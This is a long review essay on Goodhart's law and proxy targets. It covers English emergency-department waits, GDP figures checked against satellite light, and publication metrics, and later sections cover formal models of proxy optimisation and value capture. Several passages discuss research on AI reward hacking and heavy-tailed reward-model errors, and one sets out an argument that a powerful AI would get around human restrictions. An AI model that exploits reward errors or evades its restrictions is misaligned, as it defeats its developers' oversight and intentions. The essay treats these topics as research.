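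Later research supports the claim that long waits are dangerous. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) describes a study by Jones and colleagues, which used two years of complete data from English emergency departments, and earlier Canadian research with similar findings. These studies don't test the target itself, so the estimate of lives saved still rests mainly on the work by Gruber and colleagues, published in a leading economics journal in 2023.

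Hospitals have not met the 95% standard for four-hour waits nationally since 2013–14, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026). Performance fell to 70.8% in 2022–23 and had recovered to only 74.9% by 2025–26. The standard formally remains in force, but since 2023 the health service has set itself lower interim targets, most recently 85% by 2028–29. It had also planned to replace the four-hour target with a set of new measures. Ministers dropped this plan, according to HSJ's *Ministers ditch NHS England's A&E target review*, and decided to hold hospitals to the existing limit and a 12-hour limit.

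Wilkinson (2026), in *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised*, reports that the share of patients who wait 12 hours or more has tripled since Covid, while the four-hour figure has gradually improved in recent years. More than 1.7 million patients waited that long. A single cut-off may be partly to blame, because a hospital gains nothing on the four-hour measure by speeding up care for someone who has already waited five hours. A shortage of beds could produce the same pattern, though. The evidence that the target saved lives comes from years when most hospitals were meeting it, so it may be a poor guide to the target's effects when hospitals miss it for a quarter of their patients.

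### Economic growth and night-time lights

Governments usually publish their own figures for economic growth, and the people who compile them may work for politicians who benefit from good figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, checked these figures against satellite records of light at night. Countries tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and this light is much harder to fake than a number in a spreadsheet.

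Light measured by satellite is too rough a guide to GDP to show a country's true growth directly, so Martinez compared how much reported GDP rises with a given increase in light under different types of government. In data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, the same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary.

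Other differences between economies might affect the gap, such as how much they rely on farming or how many homes have electricity. Martinez adjusts for many of these, but the better evidence is that the gap is larger when governments have more to gain. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates*, he found that it widened in years of low growth and before elections. He also told the Harris School of Public Policy that the excess growth appears mainly in public investment and government consumption, and not in foreign trade, which outsiders can check. Differences in street lighting or electrification probably wouldn't produce that pattern.

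Democracies may overstate growth too. The economist Ho Fai Chan and co-authors found that, in democracies, overstating growth by around 1% was associated with a 0.5% rise in the share of voters who intended to support the government.

None of this research shows that the false figures made people in autocracies poorer. If an economy grows by 2% and the government reports 2.7%, it has still grown by 2%. Bad statistics could well lead to bad decisions, but satellite images can't show how often that has happened. They also can't show whether growth was good for people, and even honest figures wouldn't close the gap between GDP and welfare.

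People inside a government may know about the problem long before outsiders do, but it can be dangerous for them to say so. The Becker Friedman Institute cites the Soviet census of 1937, after which the state executed civil servants because the results were unsatisfactory. Even a census, like the one Campbell trusted in Chicago, can be distorted if a government cares enough about the result.

Outsiders can use satellite data to expose false figures, but they can't make a government correct them. Publicity might help in some places. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares the GDP that cities report with how brightly they are lit at night, and finds less over-reporting where social media posts give specific economic data. It finds no similar pattern for posts that mention GDP without such data. This is only a correlation, and cities with honest officials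 may also be more willing to publish data.

### Publications and citations

Universities often judge researchers by how many papers they publish and how often others cite them. For *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics* (2019), Michael Fire and Carlos Guestrin examined more than 120 million papers. They found that the number of papers had soared, papers had become shorter, and lists of authors and references had become longer. Researchers also cited their own work more. Fire and Guestrin conclude that publication and citation counts have become much less useful as measures of success.

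It is much harder to say whether science itself got worse, because nobody has a second measure of scientific discovery to compare, as Chicago had a second test. Some of the changes may also have innocent causes. Author lists, for example, would have grown anyway as projects became larger and more specialised. Researchers noticed the problem themselves, and in 2012 a group of journal editors and publishers drafted a declaration in San Francisco against judging individual scientists by journal impact factors. But the declaration doesn't bind the committees that hire and promote people, and a young researcher who ignores the counts while others still use them takes a considerable risk.

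### From local targets to a whole civilisation

These cases are good evidence that rewarding a proxy tends to make it a less accurate measure of the goal, but much weaker evidence that performance on the goal itself usually gets worse. The clearest example of harm is the eye patients who lost their vision, and this happened at one hospital in a system where many other patients were getting treatment sooner. In Chicago, pupils probably learned more than before, though less than the Iowa scores suggested.

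Researchers could find this out because they could make comparisons with places that didn't have the target. Bevan and Hood used Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Jacob used other midwestern cities. If every country pursued the same proxy at once, no such comparison would be possible. Gruber and colleagues faced a small version of this problem because the four-hour target covered all of England. They got round it only because the target had a sharp limit, which had a visible effect in the data. A proxy such as GDP has no such limit, since governments just want more of it.

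The choice of cases also makes it hard to generalise. Researchers can study a failure properly only if a second measure exists, and such failures are probably easier than most to notice and correct. But gaming and scandals attract more attention than targets that work, so the published cases may make targets look worse than they usually are. These biases have opposite effects, and nobody has a random sample of targets to show which is stronger.

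Most of the people involved also seem to have kept their original values. Chicago's head of schools invited two economists to look for cheating in his classrooms, and members of Parliament were alarmed when they heard about the eye patients. They could recognise a failure because they still cared about learning and health. But the studies mostly measured scores, waits and reported growth, so we can't tell from them whether years of working to a target had changed what some teachers or managers cared about.

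Even with these advantages, correction was slow. Chicago took about six years to fire its first group of cheating teachers, and it was still arguing about test security in 2020. England has kept the four-hour limit for more than 20 years, partly for good reasons, but has repeatedly changed the percentage hospitals must achieve. A civilisation that pursued the wrong proxy would have no outside comparison, and perhaps nobody who remembered what the proxy was for.

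## When pursuing a proxy harder makes things worse

In Chicago's schools and England's emergency departments, pressure to improve a proxy seems to have done some good, though less than the official figures suggested. It may have helped because the pressure was limited. A city can threaten to replace a school's staff but can't rebuild the whole school around a test. The argument's third premise, that strong pursuit of a proxy can lower true value, concerns what would happen if people could push much harder. Nobody can test this on a whole society, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, and some comes from experiments on AI systems.

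### Several features and one budget

The standard model comes from AI safety. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who cares about several features of the world and has a machine that can change the world for them. Listing everything they care about is impractical, so the person gives the machine a proxy that counts only some of the features. The same mathematics applies equally well if the machine is replaced by a ministry that runs schools.

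A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each feature. True value U(s) rises whenever any feature rises. The proxy counts fewer than L of the features and rises with each one it counts. Because resources are limited, people can only reach states where C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a cost function that rises with every feature. Each feature also has a floor below which it cannot fall.

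Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of these four features. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four features' values can add up to at most 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. If no feature can fall below zero, the best ranking gives each feature a 5, for a total of 20. The ranking that maximises the proxy gives about 7.1 to each of the two measured features and nothing to the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their plot of the process over time, true value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two features the proxy includes.

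"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that maximising the proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum. Suppose the proxy is as high as it can go, but community well-being is still above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't count well-being. Using those resources to increase advertising revenue would then raise the proxy, so it wasn't at its maximum. The same reasoning applies to every other unmentioned feature. This happens even if nobody dislikes well-being, because well-being uses resources that could raise the proxy.

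This proof assumes that giving up an unmentioned feature always frees some resources. This often frees money, land or working hours, but some unmentioned features help to produce the proxy. For example, a factory owner who maximises output needs workers who are well enough to work, so the owner has a reason to protect their health, though only as far as output requires. A technology that let the factory run without workers would remove that reason and bring the factory closer to the model.

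### Happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the model with only two features. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them to

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each additional unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

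The best state within the budget has equal amounts of both features, because adding a little to the smaller one always uses less of the budget than adding the same amount to the larger one. In that case 2^x is 10, x and y are both about 3.32, and true value is about 6.64. Someone who maximises x will instead cut beauty to 0. That still uses 1 unit of the budget, since 2^0 = 1, and leaves 19 for happiness. So 2^x is 19, and x is about 4.25. With no beauty, true value is also about 4.25.

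Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best achievable state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting state minus the value of the state that maximises the proxy, so it is negative if people end up better off than they began.

| Starting point (x, y) | Value at the start | Value after maximising x | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
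|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.4 | −0.25 |

Both societies miss the best outcome by the same amount. But the society that starts at (3, 3) loses more than a quarter of what it had, while the one that starts at (2, 2) gains a little. Societies with more to lose are therefore more likely to suffer from maximising a proxy, at least in this example.

The model doesn't specify the route to the maximum, but suppose that people use up any spare resources before they sacrifice beauty. The state (3, 3) uses 16 of the 20 units, so happiness can rise to 3.58 without any loss of beauty, which brings true value up to 6.58. After that, every gain in happiness reduces beauty. When happiness reaches 4, beauty has fallen to 2 and true value is back to 6. All the remaining beauty is lost as happiness rises by the last quarter of a unit.

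So at 94% of the proxy's maximum, people are still as well off as when they started, and nearly all the harm comes in the final 6%. Real institutions may never get that close to the maximum, which could be reassuring. But the pattern also means that a long period without harm is poor evidence that the next step is safe. With a different cost function, the damage could start much earlier.

### When the end point is worse than the start

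Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition, called *compactness*, under which maximising an incomplete proxy does harm. For every level of value u, the set of states that are within people's resources and worth at least u, ignoring the floors, must be closed (it includes its own boundary) and bounded (it doesn't stretch to infinity). Roughly, this means people can't keep giving up one feature without limit and make up for it with others.

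The happiness and beauty example meets this condition. Whatever people sacrifice, happiness can't rise above about 4.32, because 2^x can't exceed 20. If beauty could fall to −10, maximising happiness would produce a world worth about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if compactness holds and a feature the proxy omits has a low enough floor, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level.

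Neth objects that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. The society that starts at (2, 2) meets the condition, but it ends up better off because beauty can't fall below 0.

The compactness condition is too strong because it never holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we convert every value of x + y to a new scale that runs from 0 to 1 and keeps all the states in the same order. People who maximise happiness still end up in the same bad corner. But every feasible state is now worth more than 0, however much of a feature people have given up. So if we ignore the floors, the set of states worth at least 0 is unbounded and therefore not compact. Since the condition depends on the choice of scale and the harm doesn't, the condition can't be what explains the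 harm.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimums, so it can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

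In the example, Minimal Balance holds for both societies, since the best state contains plenty of beauty. Actual Balance holds only for the society that starts at (3, 3), because the best state without any beauty is worth 4.25, which is less than that society's starting value of 6 but more than the other's starting value of 4.

Minimal Balance can also fail. Suppose x and y draw equally on a budget of 5, so x + y ≤ 5, and true value is x + 2y while the proxy is y. Putting everything into y gives the highest true value, 10, so a society that maximises the proxy and lets x fall to zero has made the right choice.

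These conditions also assume less about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only that we can say which states are better than others, even if we can't compare them all. So the argument doesn't need a precise numerical scale of value. But people who disagree about which states are better could also disagree about whether Actual Balance holds.

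Actual Balance seems a better explanation than compactness, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. If maximising a proxy eliminates a feature, and a world without that feature would be worse than ours, then obviously maximising the proxy will make things worse. We still have to decide whether particular proxies meet this condition. For GDP, this depends on whether it leaves out anything so important that no amount of output could make up for losing it. Friendship and political freedom are plausible candidates. But the floors matter here too, because if people would go on making friends whatever the economy rewarded, friendship might never fall low enough for the loss to outweigh the gains.

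Neth also points out that the results concern only the long run. They describe where the process ends if people keep maximising the same proxy, but not how long it takes or how much good it does on the way. The model leaves out uncertainty, people who game the proxy, and outside events that might interrupt the process.

### When extreme scores are mostly errors

Pursuing a proxy harder can also make things worse even when resources aren't scarce, if the highest scores are mostly errors. In the earlier example of a noisy test, selecting for higher scores always helped, but the real improvement was only half the increase in scores.

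When a proxy contains a few large errors, selecting harder on it can make the results worse. Suppose pupils' learning is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a test measures it perfectly, except that a clerical mistake gives one pupil in 1,000 an extra 10 points. A school that admits everyone with a score above 2 gets pupils whose average learning is about 2.3. If it raises the threshold to 3, the average falls to about 1.9, because correct scores above 3 are nearly as rare as clerical mistakes. At a threshold of 5, nearly every admitted pupil got in through a clerical mistake, and their average learning is close to 0, about the same as for pupils chosen at random.

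The general result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution has a *light tail* because its large values become rare very fast. The clerical mistakes never exceed 10 points, so they don't strictly have a heavy tail, but they have much the same effect at these thresholds.

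In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two theorems about selecting everything that scores above a threshold t, where the error in the score is independent of the goal. If the error has a very light tail, such as that of a normal distribution, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected value of the goal grows without limit as t rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected value of the goal returns to its ordinary average as t rises, as if nobody had selected at all. The results differ because an extreme score takes both a good result and a lucky error when the tails are light, while a single enormous error can produce one when the error's tail is heavy.

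They call the second outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", but the name overstates the harm, because the selection is useless but no worse than a random choice. Selection does harm only if the goal falls as the error rises, for example because both draw on the same resources. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which version applies.

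Thicker tails in the error don't always mean more harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption that goal and error are independent, and includes a case where the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter, though still heavy, tail.

Kwa and colleagues also show that limiting how far behaviour changes may not be enough. AI developers often train a language model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. To limit the effect of the reward model's mistakes, they penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. But suppose the language model behaves normally 999,999 times in a million, and the other time produces an answer that is mistakenly scored at 10 million. Its average score rises by about 10, although its behaviour has hardly changed. With heavy-tailed errors, a system can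 therefore get an arbitrarily high average score despite this penalty while being no more useful than before.

Kwa and colleagues then examined two fairly small reward models, using tens of thousands of pieces of text. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the best they found scored only about 2 points above average. This is mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and they think the errors probably aren't independent of the goal. They also warn that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future proxies may have them.

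In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more pessimistically that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation. They reason that nobody can write down exactly what people want from such a system, so nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy or find the breaking point in advance. The discrepancy can also grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out. They are convincing about the difficulty of finding the breaking point. But if we can't measure the tail, we can't rule out the milder outcomes either, and we can't infer how often something will go wrong from the number of ways it could.

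### Turning points in experiments

Researchers can increase the pressure on an AI system in small steps and repeat the experiment as often as they like, which they can't do with a school system. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in 2023. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains, they used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, treated its scores as the truth, and trained systems to do well on a proxy for those scores. As the systems moved further from their original behaviour, the fixed model's scores rose and then declined. Other researchers later found the same pattern in a training method that doesn't use a separate reward model.

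One reason this happens, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains, is that strong optimisation pushes a system towards unusual outputs that hardly appeared in the evaluator's training data. The evaluator then has little basis for judging them, and superficial signs of quality dominate the score. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

Newer work tries to predict where the turning point will come. It often uses *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model produces n answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means a wider search, so n is a simple measure of optimisation pressure. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers get higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more.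 The top answer is usually right when there are only a few samples, but with enough samples, some wrong answer will get an extremely high score by chance, and the results get worse.

If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of right and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose that right answers score 1 point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the formula puts the crossover at about 7 samples. If it is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 samples, and if it is 1.1, at about 5 × 10²¹, which nobody will ever reach. The formula is only an approximation, especially for small n, but it shows how a modest difference in the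 errors can decide whether the turning point matters at all. It also supports the claim by Maier and colleagues that the breaking point is hard to find in advance.

Pursuing some proxies harder never makes results worse. *Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that, for bounded rewards with independent errors, best-of-n sampling can keep improving results, stop improving them, or return them to the average for a single random answer, depending on the tail of the error distribution. On a standard benchmark, the problems were concentrated in code generation, so the same amount of sampling can be safe for one kind of task and harmful for another.

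Not every error in a proxy does harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward models' errors by their effect on training and finds that some help. A familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. But giving a bad answer a mediocre score can also do harm if that score is above the system's current average. The system may then move towards the bad answer and stay near it for a while, which slows its progress even though the best answer still has the highest score.

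These experiments confirm that optimising an ordinary proxy can help at first and then do harm. They don't show where the turning point would be for a measure such as GDP. A reward model can compare thousands of answers in a few minutes, whereas a government tries a handful of policies over several years, and many people can object.

### Proxies that pass a strict test

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether testing a proxy strictly enough before anyone maximises it could rule out disaster. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if maximising it without limit brings true value down to its lowest possible level.

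Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to the setting where both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings where one of them turns, and 0 to the setting where both turn and crash. Suppose a proxy gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash a 1. Anyone who maximises this proxy will crash the trains, even though it is right about three of the four settings. With 20 switches there would be about a million settings, and a single wrong value could be enough to cause a crash.

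The more general result concerns a world that can vary continuously, such as one made of a fixed number of atoms in a limited space. Testers draw states at random, compare the proxy with true value, and accept the proxy if the two differ by more than a set tolerance in less than a set share of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that for any tolerance and share above zero, some catastrophic proxy passes the test. They construct one by adding to true value a spike at the worst possible state, high enough that the proxy rates this state above all others and narrow enough that random draws almost never land on it.

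A proxy that includes every feature can still fail, because it may give the features the wrong weights. Suppose a society in Neth's example maximises 4x + y, which counts both features but makes happiness four times as important as it should be. It ends up with x = 4 and y = 2, which is worth 6, so this moderate mistake loses fairly little compared with the best possible 6.64. If the mistake is more extreme and the society maximises 20x + y, beauty falls to 0 and the society loses as much as if the proxy had left beauty out.

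This kind of damage has a limit, because maximising a proxy that counts every feature always leads to a state in which no feature can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the set of feasible states is bounded, a badly weighted proxy can lead to the least valuable state of this kind but to nothing worse. In the happiness and beauty example, that state is worth 4.25, while the worst feasible state has neither happiness nor beauty and is worth 0. A total catastrophe would need an unusual set of feasible states, which Cross and colleagues describe as possible but "not terribly natural".

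These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to adopt one. Cross and colleagues emphasise this, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to fit human values well. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need to know how likely each proxy is to arise, which their model doesn't include. A spike at the worst possible state is also very artificial. It becomes less far-fetched if people are paid to look for exceptions, as the residents of Hanoi were in effect when they discovered rat farming. But they found a way to earn money from a bad outcome, which is much easier than finding the worst possible state of the world.

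*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless people specify that proxy in astronomical detail. But here too, the harm depends on the agent's capabilities. If they are limited enough, some proxy can lead to better results than today's even without that much detail. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

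### How much optimisation is too much?

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) define a weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", under which almost any goal that people specify would lead to human extinction if an agent pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true.

It is easy to confuse the weak version with a stronger, *uniform* version. The difference lies in the order of the words "every" and "some":

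- **Weak version:** for almost every specified goal, there is some amount of optimisation that leads to extinction.
- **Uniform version:** there is some amount of optimisation beyond which almost every specified goal leads to extinction.

Similarly, every lock can have a key without any one key opening them all. Under the weak version, the dangerous amount can differ from goal to goal, and for some goals it may be far beyond anything people or machines could achieve. The weak version could therefore be true even if there were no real danger, so people who worry about extinction and people who don't could both accept it.

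Even the uniform version's single threshold might also be out of reach, so the result doesn't tell us what we most need to know about a particular proxy. We need to know how much optimisation it takes before more becomes harmful, before people are worse off than at the start, and before the damage is irreversible. These amounts can vary widely. In the best-of-n example, performance eventually declines in all three cases, but the crossover comes at 7 samples in one and at 5 × 10²¹ in another.

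The same distinction applies to existential catastrophes that people survive. Even if pursuing any fixed proxy would eventually destroy most of what we value, it wouldn't follow that our present proxies will do so at a level of technology we might reach, or that we would keep them fixed for that long.

Kovarik and colleagues doubt that a simple model could show whether pursuing a proxy harder would lead to extinction. They examine an argument that a powerful AI with a badly specified goal would dismantle whatever humans need to survive and get around any restrictions people placed on it. A model that tested this argument couldn't treat things like happiness as ready-made variables, because the argument depends on how hard such things are to define. It would also have to let almost everything in the modelled world change, include extinction as a possible outcome, and give the agent some realistic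 way around its restrictions.

Neth's example doesn't meet these conditions, since happiness and beauty are simply numbers in it and nobody can die. It still serves its original purpose of showing how a proxy can do harm when resources are limited, but it can't show whether the harm would ever extend to extinction. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met all the conditions would be too complicated to analyse rigorously. If so, the lack of a proof is very little evidence about whether the danger is real.

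## How people and institutions adopt the measure as their aim

Neth's imaginary society maximises happiness until no beauty is left, although its members value both. Real people might notice this and stop, but by then they could care about the proxy itself, which is the argument's fourth premise. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) gives the example of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They also cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

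### Value capture and its kinds

On Nguyen's definition, value capture happens when three conditions hold:

1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. The agent is in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of some value, typically a simplified, standardised or numerical one.
3. This version, without any modification, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in that area of life.

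Some people and groups replace a value they already had with a ready-made version, while others adopt the ready-made version before they have worked out their own.

People can use a proxy without being captured by it. Suppose a woman feels stiff and clumsy after too many hours at her laptop. She wants to feel well in her body, but that is hard to act on in a busy week, so she aims for a number of steps instead. After a few months she still judges the target by her original value, asking herself whether she feels better and changing or dropping the target if she doesn't. Similarly, a future immigration lawyer may want to attend a highly ranked law school because it will give her influence, but accept a lower rank for better training in the work she wants to do.

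In *wholesale capture*, people change what they would say they value. Someone who chose a career for the joy of it, for example, may come to care only about the money. In *application capture*, people describe their values as they always did but judge success by the metric. An academic may sincerely say he cares about truth and understanding, yet judge his articles by their citations and journal rank, and then write more articles like the ones that did well. Nguyen suspects that application capture is just as common. It is also harder to detect, because this academic would still report the same values in a survey.

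Nguyen experienced something like this himself. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he went into philosophy because he loved strange questions about beauty and the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments, became obsessed with moving up the rankings, and began to write technical philosophy that bored him. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his January 2026 book of the same name, he nearly left the profession before he gave up on the rankings and returned to what interested him. So capture can be reversed, at least by someone who remembers what he used to care about and is in a position to take the risk.

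### Law schools and their applicants

Nguyen's main evidence comes from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked every year since 1990. The sociologists Sauder and Espeland interviewed 140 law school administrators, teachers and other staff for *Fear of Falling* (2007). Many deans had a low opinion of the rankings but still spent more on marketing, to improve their school's reputation score, and on scholarships for applicants with high test scores. They feared losing good students, donations and university funding if their rank fell. One administrator wanted to ignore the rankings, but the university president wouldn't allow it.

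These deans were mostly responding to incentives. *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification* (Espeland, 2016) quotes several who called manipulating rankings disgusting, dishonourable or shameful. Their shame implies that they still believed in the professional standards they were compromising. In some schools, though, people may have begun to value rank for its own sake. One law professor described a retirement party where the dean received a crystal number to commemorate the school's rise by one place, as if this had been the dean's greatest achievement.

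The applicants are a more plausible example of value capture. Law schools used to differ more in their aims, with some focused on research and others on corporate law or serving poor communities, so applicants had to think about what they wanted. Nguyen, drawing on Espeland and Sauder's later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, says that most applicants now seem to care directly about rank and assume they should attend the "best" school that admits them. The book reports, from more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators, that applicants treat rankings as judgments of their own abilities and that many see rejection from a top-tier school as a personal failure.

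The rankings affect where people apply. Sauder and Espeland found that each one-place rise within the top 50 brought a school about 19 more applications on average. But an applicant might follow the rankings closely without valuing rank itself. Students said that one of their main reasons for paying attention was that they expected rank to affect their job prospects. They had some grounds for this, since 72% of the 221 law firm representatives in one survey said the rankings had affected how they saw law schools. An applicant who chooses the higher-ranked school for this reason is responding to an incentive, much as the deans were.

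To separate the two explanations, we would need to know whether applicants would still want the higher-ranked school if no employer cared. Sauder and Espeland didn't test this, and they left how applicants use rankings as a question for future research. The sense of personal failure is better evidence of capture, since a purely practical applicant would be disappointed about the job prospects but wouldn't feel judged. There may also be application capture. AAUP's *How Law School Rankings Change Legal Education*, a review of the book, notes that the rankings leave out teaching quality, tuition fees and other factors that students named among the most important in their choice.

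### Governments and the Human Development Index

Governments may adopt a measure as their aim even when no concrete rewards depend on it, as happened with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income into a single score for each country. The committee behind the index published it with a long report on the complexity of quality of life, and said clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report but became very keen to improve their rank. Nguyen, who takes this case from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, concludes that entire cultures of government adopted the metric as their aim.

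The evidence for this claim is thin. The case chapters of Merry's *The Seductions of Quantification* deal with other indicators, on violence against women, sex trafficking and human rights. A good rank can also be useful even if no prize comes with it. The New Republic's *Why Do-Gooders Love Development Statistics* describes representatives of India, Ukraine, Indonesia and other countries who told investors and journalists about their best rankings and left out the bad ones. A finance minister who wants foreign investment has a reason to care about rankings even if his idea of a good life hasn't changed.

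People who read the index may also check it against their own judgment. The economist John Kay points out in *Do not discount what you cannot measure* that if Iceland weren't near the top and Sierra Leone near the bottom, we would change the index and not our opinion of the two countries. Anyone who would do that still has a view of human development that doesn't depend on the score. A minister who has promised to move his country up ten places may find it harder to keep such a view.

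### Why people prefer clear measures

Part of Nguyen's explanation is that numbers can sway people's private reasoning because they are easy to take in. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement if it is easy to take in, for example because they have heard it before or because it is in a legible typeface. Numbers are familiar and easy to compare, so an applicant may trust a school's rank more than a vague feeling that she would be happy somewhere else. The research is about whether people accept claims as true, and applying it to how they come to value things is Nguyen's own extension.

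Clear measures are also a relief. It is hard to know whether one is a good parent, or how to weigh time with one's children against an evening's work, but a score is definite. Nguyen compares this relief to the pleasure of games, in which players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they have done.

A score also makes people's aims easier to understand. Nguyen gets odd looks when he tells other adults that he likes yo-yos, but they would see the point at once if he were trying to break a record. The same problem is more serious in a large organisation, where people have to justify their decisions to strangers. A teacher who says that her class has become more curious is asking them to trust her judgement, which she doesn't do, or doesn't seem to do, when she reports a 5% rise in marks.

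Nguyen borrows an example from Theodore Porter, who studied how officials came to rely on numbers. People in England once measured land in *hides*. One hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor land. A king would have treated his soldiers more fairly by giving each of them one hide than by giving each of them ten acres. But only people who knew the local soil, weather and game could say how big a hide was, so a distant official couldn't administer the system. An acre is the same size everywhere, and it is useful to a central government because it leaves out what the land is like.

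Groups can feel this pressure even when they choose their own targets. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised account of a campaign to protect the humanities at his university. The professors settled on 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour, because the administration would understand these targets and later committees could track them. Nguyen would have liked to push for creativity too, but nobody had a usable measure of it. He calls it *value swamping* when targets that people helped to set come to dominate their reasoning.

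If clarity attracts people to measures, they should be less attached to measures that contradict each other. Business schools offer a rough test because they have five or six influential rankings, which often give quite different results. Business school deans told Sauder and Espeland that small changes in rank mattered less than they did for law schools, and that outsiders were somewhat more sceptical of the rankings. This fits Nguyen's explanation, although it rests on the deans' impressions.

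### What Nguyen thinks people lose

Nguyen doesn't object to values that come from other people. A friend taught him to love jazz, and over the years he worked out for himself what moved him in it. He thinks values serve us best when we adjust them to our own character and circumstances, which we do by living with them for a while and noticing how they feel. When he took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and it made him miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs he could do with as much control as possible, and came home rested and happy.

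People who adopt an institution's metric unchanged cannot make this adjustment. For example, Fitbit users can't change how the device counts steps to suit their own idea of health. Better metrics would help only a little, because an institution needs the same measure for everyone, and a measure that suits people on average may suit very few individuals. Nguyen is less sure that capture violates people's autonomy. He argued that it does in an earlier version of the paper but dropped the argument, partly because even the most independent people get many of their values from others.

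### Does the change outlast the incentive?

Value capture would be much less worrying if people went back to their old motives as soon as a reward or penalty ended. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known field experiment on this, conducted at ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., but some parents came late, and a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six dropped the fine without explanation.

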